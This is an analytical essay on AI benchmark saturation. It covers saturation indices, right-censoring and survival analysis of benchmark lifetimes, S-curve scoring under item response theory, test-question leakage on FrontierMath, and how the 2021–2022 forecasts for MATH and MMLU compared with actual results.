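S is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with chance variation, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and S was 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam the gap was 11.4 points, and S was 0.22.

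The quantity m is the effective number of questions. Normally it would be n, the actual number, but the researchers use n^α with α set to 0.5, which is the square root of n, so the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam count as 50. They did this because test sizes ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest tests would otherwise have tiny standard errors and almost never appear saturated.

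A lot depends on that choice. Suppose a benchmark has 198 questions, the leader scores 94% and the fifth-best system scores 90%.

- With α = 0.5, m is about 14 and the standard error is 10.2 points. R is 0.39 and S is 0.86, which is high saturation.
- With α = 1, m is 198 and the standard error is 2.7 points. R is 1.47 and S is 0.11, which is low saturation.

Even with α = 1, the four-point gap isn't statistically significant at the usual 95% level, which requires R above 1.96. The benchmark would have "low" saturation even though we couldn't be confident that the leader was better than the fifth system.

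This happens because equally good systems rarely get equal scores. Suppose five systems have the same ability and make their mistakes independently. The gap between their highest and lowest scores would average about 1.6 standard errors. With α = 1, an R of 1.6 gives S ≈ 0.07, so the index would usually fail to detect that the systems are equally good. With α = 0.5 and 198 questions, the same gap gives S ≈ 0.83. The square root therefore makes the index more useful here, although it has no basis in sampling theory.

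When Akhtar and colleagues raised the setting α from 0.5 to 1, the ranking of benchmarks changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18%) kept the same label. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. Some of these are stagnant rather than saturated. LiveBench, a set of questions that its builders update regularly, has a saturation index (S) of 0.99, higher than MATH-500, even though its top scores are only around 79%. The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it doesn't measure how much room for improvement remains. Fewer than 29 of the 60 must therefore meet the paper's own definition of saturation, which requires scores near the ceiling.

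The index also gives another date for GPQA Diamond. In the paper's data, from about autumn 2025, the five leaders scored between 82.9% and 87.7%. With 198 questions, S comes to 0.88. By this measure the benchmark had high saturation before any of those systems had reached 90%. (The paper lists GPQA Diamond with 564 questions, which would give 0.80 and the same label.)

### Do older benchmarks show more saturation?

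Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% of those more than 60 months old. The average saturation index rose from 0.51 in the youngest group to 0.52 in the middle group and 0.60 in the oldest. The trend wasn't statistically significant. If each of the three age groups had about 20 benchmarks, the 11.6-point difference in the share with high saturation between the youngest and oldest groups would be smaller than its standard error of about 16 points.

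The paper's summary is more confident than this and lists saturation "rates increasing with age" among the main findings. A statistical model covering age, test size, popularity and several other properties gives some further support, since age and test size had the most consistent links with saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, calls the age trend suggestive. That seems to me a fair description of the numbers, but the trend seems too weak to support a general law that benchmarks saturate as they age.

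The link with test size is partly built into the formula. If the scores stay at 94% and 90% and only the number of questions changes, S is 0.86 with 198 questions, 0.61 with 2,000 and 0.21 with 20,000. The effect is real, because larger tests measure small differences more precisely, but it would have appeared in the index even if all 60 benchmarks had had the same gap between their top scores.

Another widely repeated finding, that hiding the test questions doesn't prevent saturation, rests on only four benchmarks with private test data out of 60. Even if secrecy halved the rate of high saturation, from 48% to 24%, two or more of the four would still show high saturation about a quarter of the time, so a sample this small could easily miss a large benefit. Akhtar and colleagues nevertheless list private test sets under "Myth Busting" in their conference slides.

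### Why one snapshot can't show that lifetimes have shrunk

A snapshot records whether a benchmark is saturated on a particular day, but not when it became saturated. A saturated benchmark that is 70 months old could have lasted 12 months or 69, and we would need to know which before comparing it with a newer one.

The small difference between age groups may still look like evidence that benchmark lifetimes are shortening. Older benchmarks have had at least three more years to saturate, so if lifetimes had stayed the same, we might expect a much larger share of them than of newer ones to be saturated. One explanation for the small difference is that newer benchmarks saturate faster.

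But the way benchmarks entered the sample could produce the same result. Developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark once scores are high. An old benchmark that saturated quickly may have disappeared from their reports before 2022, while one that took years to saturate had more chances to appear in five of them. The old benchmarks in the sample would then be unusually slow to saturate. The researchers also added widely cited benchmarks such as GLUE, which partly offsets this bias, but nobody knows by how much.

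The snapshot is even harder to interpret because progress on a stagnant benchmark can resume. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, where this happened after a breakthrough in methods. Such a benchmark would have counted as used up in one year's snapshot and as informative in the next.

### Right-censoring, and how to correct for it

Even with exact saturation dates, an analyst who averages only the benchmarks that have already saturated could find a decline that never happened. Suppose researchers release four benchmarks every year, and they last 12, 24, 36 and 48 months. The true average is always 30 months, but if the analyst groups benchmarks by release year, the most recent years will show a lower average because their longer-lasting benchmarks haven't saturated yet.

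| Age of the group | Lifetimes completed so far | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 12, 24, 36, 48 | 30 months |
| 42 months | 12, 24, 36 | 24 months |
| 30 months | 12, 24 | 18 months |
| 18 months | 12 | 12 months |

Benchmark lifetimes seem to have fallen from 30 months to 12, but they never changed. The apparent fall occurs because three benchmarks in the newest group will last longer but are too new for their full lifetimes to be measured.

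Medical researchers have the same problem with people who are still alive when a study ends. The statistics tutorial *Survival and time-to-event* uses health data of this kind.

Survival analysis keeps these unfinished cases and uses what we know about them. The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, goes through the ages at which benchmarks saturate. At each age it takes the benchmarks still under observation and calculates the share that survive. Multiplying the shares together gives the proportion that last beyond that age:

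P(lifetime > t) = product of (1 − d/r) over all ages up to t

Here r is the number of benchmarks still unsaturated and under observation just before a given age, and d is the number that saturate at that age.

The oldest and newest groups in the table contain eight benchmarks. At 12 months, two of the eight saturate, so 75% survive. At 18 months, the three remaining new benchmarks leave the calculation, because we don't know when they will saturate. At 24 months, one of the three remaining old benchmarks saturates, which leaves 75% × 2/3 = 50%. The same calculation gives 25% at 36 months and zero at 48. These proportions are correct, even though we never saw three of the eight saturate. A plain average of the five completed lifetimes would have given 26.4 months instead of 30.

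An analyst can look for a trend by comparing the groups at an age they have all reached. By 18 months, one in four benchmarks in every group in the table has saturated, so there is no sign that the time to saturation is shortening.

A real comparison would need many more benchmarks. If the share that saturate within 18 months had doubled from 25% to 50%, an analyst would need about 58 benchmarks in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. Each group would be nearly as large as Akhtar and colleagues' whole sample.

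As of October 2026, there seems to be no published survival analysis of AI benchmark lifetimes. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that future studies follow leaderboards continuously, which would supply the data for one.

A real analysis will face some difficulties that the toy example leaves out. Standard survival methods work only if the benchmarks that drop out of view have the same prospects as those that remain. If developers stop reporting a benchmark at 88% because it is nearly solved, that condition fails, and the method will overestimate how long benchmarks last. Dates are also often vague, as with MMLU. The analyst should define saturation as an event that can't be undone, such as the first score above 90%, because a tie between leading systems can end.

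### Which benchmarks get counted

Deveci and Ataman's study shows how easily a count can suggest a trend. They listed 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to evaluate their models, with results gathered by August 2025. At least one model had reached 80% on 27 of them. Of the other 25, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from earlier years.

They saw this as a sign of rapid saturation. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, a blog post about the study, Deveci (2026) writes that benchmarks are reaching saturation "at an unprecedented rate". But the benchmarks from 2025 had been out for eight months at most. We would expect new benchmarks to make up most of the unsolved group whether lifetimes were getting shorter, longer or staying the same.

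The study's claim that models had surpassed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025 is also overstated. Ten of the unsolved benchmarks were released before 2025. Even if all 27 solved ones were too, 10 of the 37 older benchmarks were still unsolved, so the unsolved share was at least 27%.

The 2023 AI Index team analysed about 50 benchmarks but published results for just over 20. Vanessa Parli of Stanford HAI explained that they left some out because there had been so little progress on them. A reader who looked only at the published benchmarks would overestimate how fast progress was that year.

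Developers drop benchmarks once scores are near the top of the scale. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no scores on MMLU or MATH-500. It also warns that a missing score doesn't prove saturation, because a developer may skip a benchmark to save money or make a model look better. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) finds that saturated benchmarks appear less often in recent reports. However, its saturated group includes benchmarks widely regarded as replaced by stronger ones, so some of that decline was inevitable.

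Many more benchmarks never attract much attention. Ott and colleagues found that, among language datasets with first results from 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as the other 78%. If nobody tests new systems on an obscure benchmark, its record score doesn't change, and we can't tell whether current systems would solve it.

Fame is probably the biggest source of bias in comparisons between old and new benchmarks. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says that benchmarks like MNIST and ImageNet "drove progress for years", whereas today the cycle is "compressed to months", but it lists no benchmark lifetimes to support this. MNIST and ImageNet are famous partly because researchers used them for so long, and most people have forgotten the short-lived benchmarks of the same period. Recent benchmarks make the news when they saturate suddenly, so the comparison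 is between some of the most durable old benchmarks and some of the least durable new ones.

### What survives the corrections

Right-censoring hides long lifetimes, but the short ones are real. Correcting for it would not change the 14 months that FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted. A forecaster has to allow for the possibility that a very hard benchmark will be finished in little more than a year.

Many benchmarks last much longer. About 45% of benchmarks more than five years old did not have high saturation on Akhtar and colleagues' index. The figure depends on α, and the sample may favour durable benchmarks, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all benchmarks saturate within months.

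The evidence for a general shortening is much weaker. The best-known benchmarks of the 1990s and 2000s did last longer than the best-known ones since 2016, though selection may explain part of the difference. Lifespans within the post-2016 group show no obvious decline, but there are too few cases to rule one out.

Even if benchmarks were lasting as long as they used to, AI progress could still be speeding up, because newer benchmarks are harder. Benchmark builders increasingly want leading models to start near zero, and *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* recommends a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. Models then have to improve more before they saturate the benchmark.

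To study progress separately from benchmark lifetimes, researchers need to measure how hard each benchmark is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates benchmark difficulty and model capability on a single scale, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. The paper says that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, but it gives this as the reason for building the scale. Its method can show models improving faster even when benchmarks last as long as before.

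## Why do scores on a new benchmark rise so fast?

Scores rise fast partly because they are percentages, which can't go below 0 or above 100. Even if AI systems improve at a steady rate, their scores on a benchmark will barely move at first, then climb steeply, then flatten out. Ho and colleagues built their common scale for models and benchmarks on this idea, which comes from item response theory, the statistics of exams taken by people.

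### The S-curve

Suppose each system has an ability A and each task a difficulty d, measured in the same units. The logistic function turns the difference into a chance of solving the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(A − d))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The same equation can be rearranged as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = A − d

The left side is called the logit of p. If every task on a benchmark has the same difficulty, a system that gains 2 logits of ability a year also gains 2 logits a year in its score. If it starts 4 logits below the tasks' difficulty, it scores 1.8% at first, 12% after one year, 50% after two, 88% after three and 98% after four. Its ability grew by the same amount every year, but its score rose by about 10 points in the first year, 38 in each of the next two and 10 in the last.

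A score of 10% is −2.197 logits and a score of 90% is +2.197, so they are 4.39 logits apart. If ability grows by g logits a year, then

years from 10% to 90% = 4.39 / g

The climb takes 2.2 years at 2 logits a year and 1.1 years at 4.

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose faster than on either, from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. That is a gain of about 6.6 logits, or 5.7 a year. At that rate a benchmark goes from 10% to 90% in about nine months. Most of the apparent acceleration late in the climb also disappears on the logit scale, where the pace was 5.2 logits a year in the first five months and 6.0 in the next nine.

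These figures are rough because the problem set changed while scores were rising. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. If no model could have been marked right on any of those 19, only about 30 of the problems were sound, and the 2025 scores of 5% and 31.3% become roughly 8% and 50%. The total gain is then about 6.1 logits, and the pace falls from 5.8 logits a year to 4.9. The final score would also have been 0.7 logits lower with two wrong answers instead of one.

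Ho and colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and it explained about 86% of the variation. A cruder curve did equally well. It stays at zero up to some level of ability, rises in a straight line to 100%, and then stays there. So the data support a steep middle between two flat ends, but they don't show exactly how the curve bends.

### Similar tasks, and tasks chosen because models fail them

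Most benchmarks mix easier and harder tasks, which makes the curve less steep because the easy tasks raise the score early and the hard ones hold it down later. Suppose a third of the tasks have a difficulty of 0, a third 3 and a third 6. A system scores 10% when its ability is about −0.9 and 90% when it is about 6.9, a distance of 7.9 logits instead of 4.39. At 4 logits a year, the climb takes two years instead of 1.1.

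Ho and colleagues allow for this with a slope, α, for each benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. When tasks are similar in difficulty, α is high and the curve is steep. Epoch AI, which publishes a curve for every benchmark in its index, takes a steep curve as a sign that the benchmark will saturate quickly. If a benchmark contains only extremely hard problems of about the same level, every system will fail it for a while, and then scores will rise quickly.

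Builders also keep scores low by removing questions that current models can answer, as Humanity's Last Exam did. This lowers the first score a lot but may not delay saturation much. Suppose that of 300 candidate questions, 100 are three logits below the best model's ability, 100 match it, and 100 are three logits above it. The model would score 50% on the whole set. The builder gives it one attempt at each question and removes the ones it answers correctly, which leaves about 5 easy questions, 50 medium ones and 95 hard ones. On a fresh attempt at these 150, the model would score 23%.

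The filter more than halves the first score, but a later model needs only about 0.8 logits more ability to reach 90% on the filtered set than on the original. At 4 logits a year, that takes about ten weeks. The filter removed easy questions but didn't make the remaining ones harder, and a question that the model narrowly failed counts the same as one that later models will keep failing for years. Real filters may work better, for example if several models screen each question or if later models share the weaknesses that let a question through the filter.

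A very low first score is also weak evidence of how soon scores will start to rise steeply. A system whose ability is four logits below a benchmark's difficulty would solve none of 50 problems about 40% of the time, and one that is ten logits below would almost always solve none. If systems improve by 4 logits a year, the second is a year and a half behind the first. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have scored well on them yet.

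Adamczewski and Bloom used a stricter filter in *FrontierMath Erdős*. From a list of 652 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, they chose 68 that were still open in August 2026, and they require a proof or disproof that a computer can check. The best of five AI systems, GPT-6 Astra, solved two problems, or 3%. FrontierMath Tier 4 began with a similar score, but a starting score doesn't show how hard the unsolved problems are or how much they vary in difficulty. Human mathematicians as well as AI models had failed to solve the Erdős problems, so some may be far harder than anything a model-based filter would select. They probably also differ widely in difficulty, which would make scores rise more slowly.

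### Faster progress across many benchmarks

If ability grows twice as fast, scores take half as long to climb from 10% to 90% on every benchmark that depends on that ability. The best evidence of such a speedup comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI later analyzed reasoning models separately, using data from September 2026, and found growth of 14 points a year for them and 6 for other models.

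This change in pace is large enough to matter for a single benchmark. When Tier 4 came out, the highest index score was 147.5. By the time Tier 4 was saturated, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That 18.5-point rise took 14 months, but at the old pace of 8 points a year it would have taken about 28.

The index is itself made from benchmark scores, so it would have risen even if developers had trained their models only to do well on tests. However, a single number for each model predicts scores on many benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, Ho and colleagues' version of the index explained 81% of the variation in scores on average, which would be surprising if scores on each benchmark rose for unrelated reasons.

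The acceleration is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues found that growth had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024, but their test also detected acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) has stronger evidence. It compares how well eight kinds of curve, fitted to earlier results, predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, METR's time horizon and a combined score for mathematics. Across these three, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, although several accelerating curves did nearly as well.

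Reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a faster trend. When OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, Epoch AI's two trend lines were 4.7 points apart, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. A jump like this raises scores on many benchmarks at once, and GPQA Diamond scores began to climb steeply at the same time.

It is harder to know which part of the new method was responsible, because the changes all came within a few months. Models began to write out long chains of reasoning, developers used more reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers), and models used more computing power on each question. Tools may also have helped, but the evidence is mixed. GPT-6 Astra did far better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's own method of managing its memory. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of that benchmark's problems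 in its web app, with search and code execution, and also six in Epoch AI's usual set-up.

The fourth measure, based on the WeirdML test, showed no acceleration. Models taking the test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused on these conditions in recent training, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Progress may therefore have accelerated less, or not at all, on benchmarks in fields where answers are hard to check.

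### Extra speed for famous benchmarks

Other causes raise scores only on benchmarks that people pay attention to. One is the growing number of model releases, which raises the frontier score only if somebody runs the new models on the benchmark. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

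More frequent releases keep the frontier score more up to date, but they don't make the underlying ability grow faster. If developers released a model once a year, an ability they reached on a random day would appear on a leaderboard six months later on average. With a release every seven weeks, the average wait is three and a half weeks. A benchmark could therefore saturate about five months earlier with no change in the rate of progress. Each jump would also be smaller, about two points on the index if scores rise 15 points a year. To check whether frequent releases could have created the acceleration, Epoch AI filled in the days between records with a sloping line, and still found the acceleration.

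Developers can also train models for a popular benchmark or for tasks that closely resemble it. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing nine benchmarks on which major developers had reported scores with ten on which they hadn't, all from 2024 or later. Models appeared slightly more capable on the reported ones, by 0.12 units on the paper's scale, or about two months of progress at the recent pace, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The comparison is also a weak test of targeted training, because developers can report a score on a benchmark they didn't train for, and they may choose to report the benchmarks on which their models do well.

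Companies seem to specialise. Claude models scored higher than Ho and colleagues' curve predicted on SWE-bench Verified, but lower than it predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points on software engineering. If one company puts extra effort into programming, the best score on every popular programming benchmark can rise faster than the index, even if nobody trains on a particular test.

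Leaked test questions are a more direct problem, which OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. FrontierMath offers an unusual chance to measure the effect, because OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 non-public problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions. Epoch AI has not shared the other 20. If OpenAI's models had benefited from this access, they should have done better on the 28 than on the other 20.

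Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the held-out ones, which it couldn't. On the easier tiers, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. The held-out Tier 4 problems may simply be easier, since they also made up five of the eight Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro solved. That could hide a modest benefit from access.

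GPT-6 Astra's result is more informative. Even if all seven problems that Epoch AI removed were held out, 13 held-out problems remained, and Astra got at most one of them wrong. Leaked solutions therefore can't explain why Tier 4 saturated, unless those problems leaked too.

On this evidence, faster general progress explains more of the speed than special treatment of famous benchmarks. The estimated advantage on reported benchmarks equals about two months of progress, whereas doubling the rate of progress would cut a two-year climb to one year. Models would probably have become able to solve an obscure mathematics benchmark nearly as fast as FrontierMath, although its leaderboard might never reflect this. The balance could be different for an old public benchmark whose answers have been online for years.

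### Why scores stall below 100%

The S-curve predicts some slowing near the top. Going from 90% to 99% takes 2.4 logits, more than half the distance from 10% to 90%. At 4 logits a year, that gain takes about seven months. It would take longer if a few tasks were much harder than the rest.

Faulty tasks put a limit on the score itself. To allow for this, analysts can rescale a raw score so that guessing counts as 0% and the attainable ceiling as 100%, as Epoch AI did for WeirdML:

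adjusted score = (raw score − guessing score) / (ceiling − guessing score)

Guessing scores 25% on average on a four-option test. If the ceiling is 95%, a raw score of 60% is therefore halfway from chance to the ceiling, and 90% is 93% of the way. Correcting for guessing also changes low scores substantially, reducing GPT-4's 39% on GPQA to about 19% even with a ceiling of 100%.

Errors in FrontierMath held down scores for months before anyone knew how common the errors were. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that in January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had mishandled one Tier 4 problem that GPT-5 Pro and several versions of GPT-5.2 had solved, and that the statement of another problem contained a mistake. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that by May, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole collection.

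In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88% on the corrected version, according to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, which adds that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed similar. The rise from 38% to 88% is 2.5 logits in three months, nearly twice the benchmark's overall pace. But if only about 30 of the old problems were sound, GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers were 60% of the sound ones, and the gain shrinks to 1.6 logits. A model that solved every sound problem on the old version would have scored only a little over 60%, so the benchmark would have looked stagnant even though it was saturated.

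## What did forecasters predict in 2021 and 2022, and what happened?

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and co-creator of MATH, organised the contest that produced the 12.7% forecast. In August 2021 his research group paid Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests with cash prizes, to put six questions about AI to its forecasters. According to *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), a post on his blog Bounded Regret, two were about geopolitics and four about AI capabilities. For each of those four, forecasters predicted the best score on one benchmark at the end of June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

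Two of the benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models. Something Something v2 tests whether a system can recognise what is happening in short videos. The last, adversarial CIFAR-10, uses small photographs slightly altered to fool the system.

A year later Metaculus copied the MATH and MMLU questions, and Steinhardt set out the rules for both in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. For MATH, a model could write out its working and train on anything except the test questions. A company didn't have to release the model, but it had to announce the score in a paper or through an official channel by the deadline. Steinhardt would decide unclear cases. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* excludes models trained specifically on MMLU's data.

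The prizes totaled $30,000, or $5,000 for each of the six questions. Of that total, $3,000 was for the 2022 results and $12,000 was for 2025. Between 60 and 70 people took part. If Hypermind divided the 2022 money equally among the questions, the average forecaster earned about $8 per question.

### The first year

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
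| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the crowd's 90% credible intervals. The other two results fell within the intervals, and progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than the crowd expected. If the four questions were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would miss two or more about 5% of the time. But better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, so the second miss adds less evidence of poor calibration than the first.

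The MATH miss was so large partly because of luck. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. Steinhardt's later review, *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), puts the previous record at 7%. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high. The forecasters would still have been surprised the following year, because they expected only 21% by June 2023. Minerva nearly reached their June 2025 forecast of 52% about three years early.

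### Was the contest at fault?

Steinhardt considered several excuses for the forecasters. The prizes were small, and Hypermind's contestants may have known more about politics than about machine learning. The website also limited how wide a forecast could be, so some credible intervals were narrower than forecasters wanted.

The limit probably mattered more for MMLU than for MATH. Eli Lifland, an experienced forecaster who took part, complained about the limit at the time. He later thought there was a 40% chance that a wider forecast would have included the MMLU result in his 90% interval. His MATH forecast hadn't used all the width available, and he was 90% confident that the result would have been above his 95th percentile even with no limit.

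A forecast from outside the contest is stronger evidence that MATH was hard to predict. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The group used software that accepted a distribution of any shape, and gave about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be above 50.3%. A model reached 50.3% in 2022.

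AI researchers might not have done better. When Steinhardt first saw the Hypermind forecasts, he was surprised by how fast the predicted progress was, especially the 52% for 2025. He believed most of his colleagues expected even less progress than he did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. These are impressions and an anecdote, because hardly any researchers had recorded a forecast.

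### What the forecasters missed

We know little about why the Hypermind crowd predicted 12.7%, because few forecasters explained their reasoning. They were competing for a fixed pot of money, so explaining it would have helped their rivals. Lifland, who expected even slower progress than the crowd, cited the low starting score and the difficulty of the problems.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave another reason for caution in the paper that introduced MATH. They wrote that accuracy was "increasing very slowly with model size" and that, if this continued, large gains would require better algorithms and not just bigger models. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper quote the paper in a 2023 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

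That turned out to be largely right. Minerva was very big, with 540 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but a version about a ninth of the size scored only 7 points lower. Much of the improvement came from several changes in method.

- **Step-by-step reasoning.** Google showed the model a few worked solutions, and it wrote out its own reasoning before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, this had raised the score of PaLM, the model Minerva was built on, by about 40 points. On other tasks the gain was between 5 and 25.
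- **More mathematical text.** Google gave PaLM extra training on scientific papers and web pages. Earlier programs for collecting web text had often thrown away the mathematical notation, and Google's kept it. The additional text was only about 5% as large as PaLM's original training data.
- **Voting.** Minerva solved each problem many times, and the most common answer counted. Wrong solutions tend to disagree with each other while correct ones agree, so this added almost 17 points.

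Without voting, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still far above the forecast. Cotra and Piper say the forecasters thought even 20% was extremely unlikely.

Forecasters couldn't have known about most of this in August 2021. Steinhardt dates the serious use of step-by-step prompting to PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022. But they could have known that almost nobody had tried to do well on MATH. The published scores came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, without any of the methods above. A low score after little effort is weak evidence that a benchmark is hard, so the forecast should have been much wider, with more probability on high scores.

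Forecasters also had a precedent in LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks a model for the missing last word of a passage. The best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication. A forecaster who had checked the first-year gains on older benchmarks would have found that jumps of 40 points were possible. However, the right precedent is easier to pick out afterwards, and a full list would also include benchmarks on which scores didn't rise.

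### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt made his own forecasts for June 2023 after an hour's discussion with his research group. He and the group estimated the MATH score in several ways.

The forecasters first extended the trend. Steinhardt calculated that the best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month, which would take it to 85% in another year. Scores on other benchmarks had often slowed after an early jump, so he assumed the score would rise at 60% of that pace and got a forecast of 71%.

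Then they listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better way of choosing among its answers and more training on mathematical text. They estimated that together these would add 21 points, which also gives 71%.

Finally, they asked how likely it was that nobody would publish anything better. Leading language models had been appearing about 1.7 times a year. If they appear at random, the chance of none in a year is e^−1.7, or 18%. Allowing for papers aimed specifically at mathematics, Steinhardt put the chance of no significant progress at 12%.

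He raised his median slightly to 73%, partly because the Metaculus crowd forecast was 74%. His 10th and 90th percentiles were 55% and 90%. His median for MMLU was 82%.

The results, both from versions of GPT-4, were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. They fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts, close to the middle of each. He judged that Metaculus had done slightly better. He acknowledged that two results are too few to establish that anyone is well calibrated. His forecast also wasn't independent of the crowd's, because he had moved towards it.

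Hypermind's median for MATH was 64.1%, which was reasonable, but for MMLU it was only 72.5%, and the result was again far outside the forecast. Some simple arithmetic would have warned the forecasters. Chinchilla, a model from DeepMind, held the record of 67.5%. It had scored 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of MMLU's 57, while Minerva had scored 75.0% on them. Combining the two models' strengths would therefore give

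67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

Hypermind's median forecast of 72.5% was lower than the score that two existing models could have reached together. No single model had yet reached that score, and Steinhardt gave only a 65% chance that one would within the year, but the median allowed for almost no other improvement. Hypermind's forecasters also had until mid-August to enter their forecasts, a month longer than Steinhardt took. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% in October 2022.

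One participant, commenting on Steinhardt's review, thought Hypermind's forecasters were less informed than others. He recalled that the website displayed the current record next to the forecast, which may have led people who knew little to make predictions closer to that record.

#### Right for the right reasons?

Steinhardt also compared his reasoning with what had happened. MATH scores had risen by about 19 points. He guessed that about 8 points came from training GPT-4 on its own correct step-by-step solutions, and about 11 from its larger size, better training and additional data. Less specialised mathematical training had probably lowered its score by a point.

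He had expected most of these changes but had overlooked the extra general training data that usually comes with a larger model. He had also assumed that each new record-setting model would keep all the advantages of the last one. However, GPT-4 outperformed Minerva despite having had very little specialised mathematical training by comparison.

The MATH result also depended on the rules. OpenAI's researchers raised the score by about ten points, to nearly 80%, by using a better method than voting to choose among GPT-4's solutions. Steinhardt excluded that score because the researchers had used training data that the contest didn't allow. If he had accepted it, his forecast and Metaculus' would have been too low instead of too high.

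A few weeks after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a tool that runs code. Readers of Steinhardt's review disagreed about whether such a score should count. One pointed out that a short program can solve many competition problems by trying every possible answer, and that the human baseline came from people without calculators. Another found no ban on tools in the Metaculus question. A year earlier, Steinhardt had listed calculators among the likely improvements and estimated about a 50% chance that someone would try one.

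### The targets for 2024 and 2025

The later MATH forecasts became obsolete before their deadlines. This table compares the medians from August 2021 and July 2022 with the scores.

| | June 2022 | June 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, August 2021 | 12.7% | 21% | 31% | 52% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | — | 74% | 83% | 88% |
| Best score | 50.3% | 69.6% | at least 69.6% | at least 94.8% |

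The last figure comes from a separate Metaculus question by Barnett (2021), *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. That question resolved at 94.8% on 1 January 2025, so the record six months later was at least as high. The June 2024 score is less certain because OpenAI's o1, which scored about 95%, didn't come out until that September.

Metaculus was slow to resolve its own version. Its MATH question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed in June 2025 and was still unresolved in October. Its MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), was still unresolved in November.

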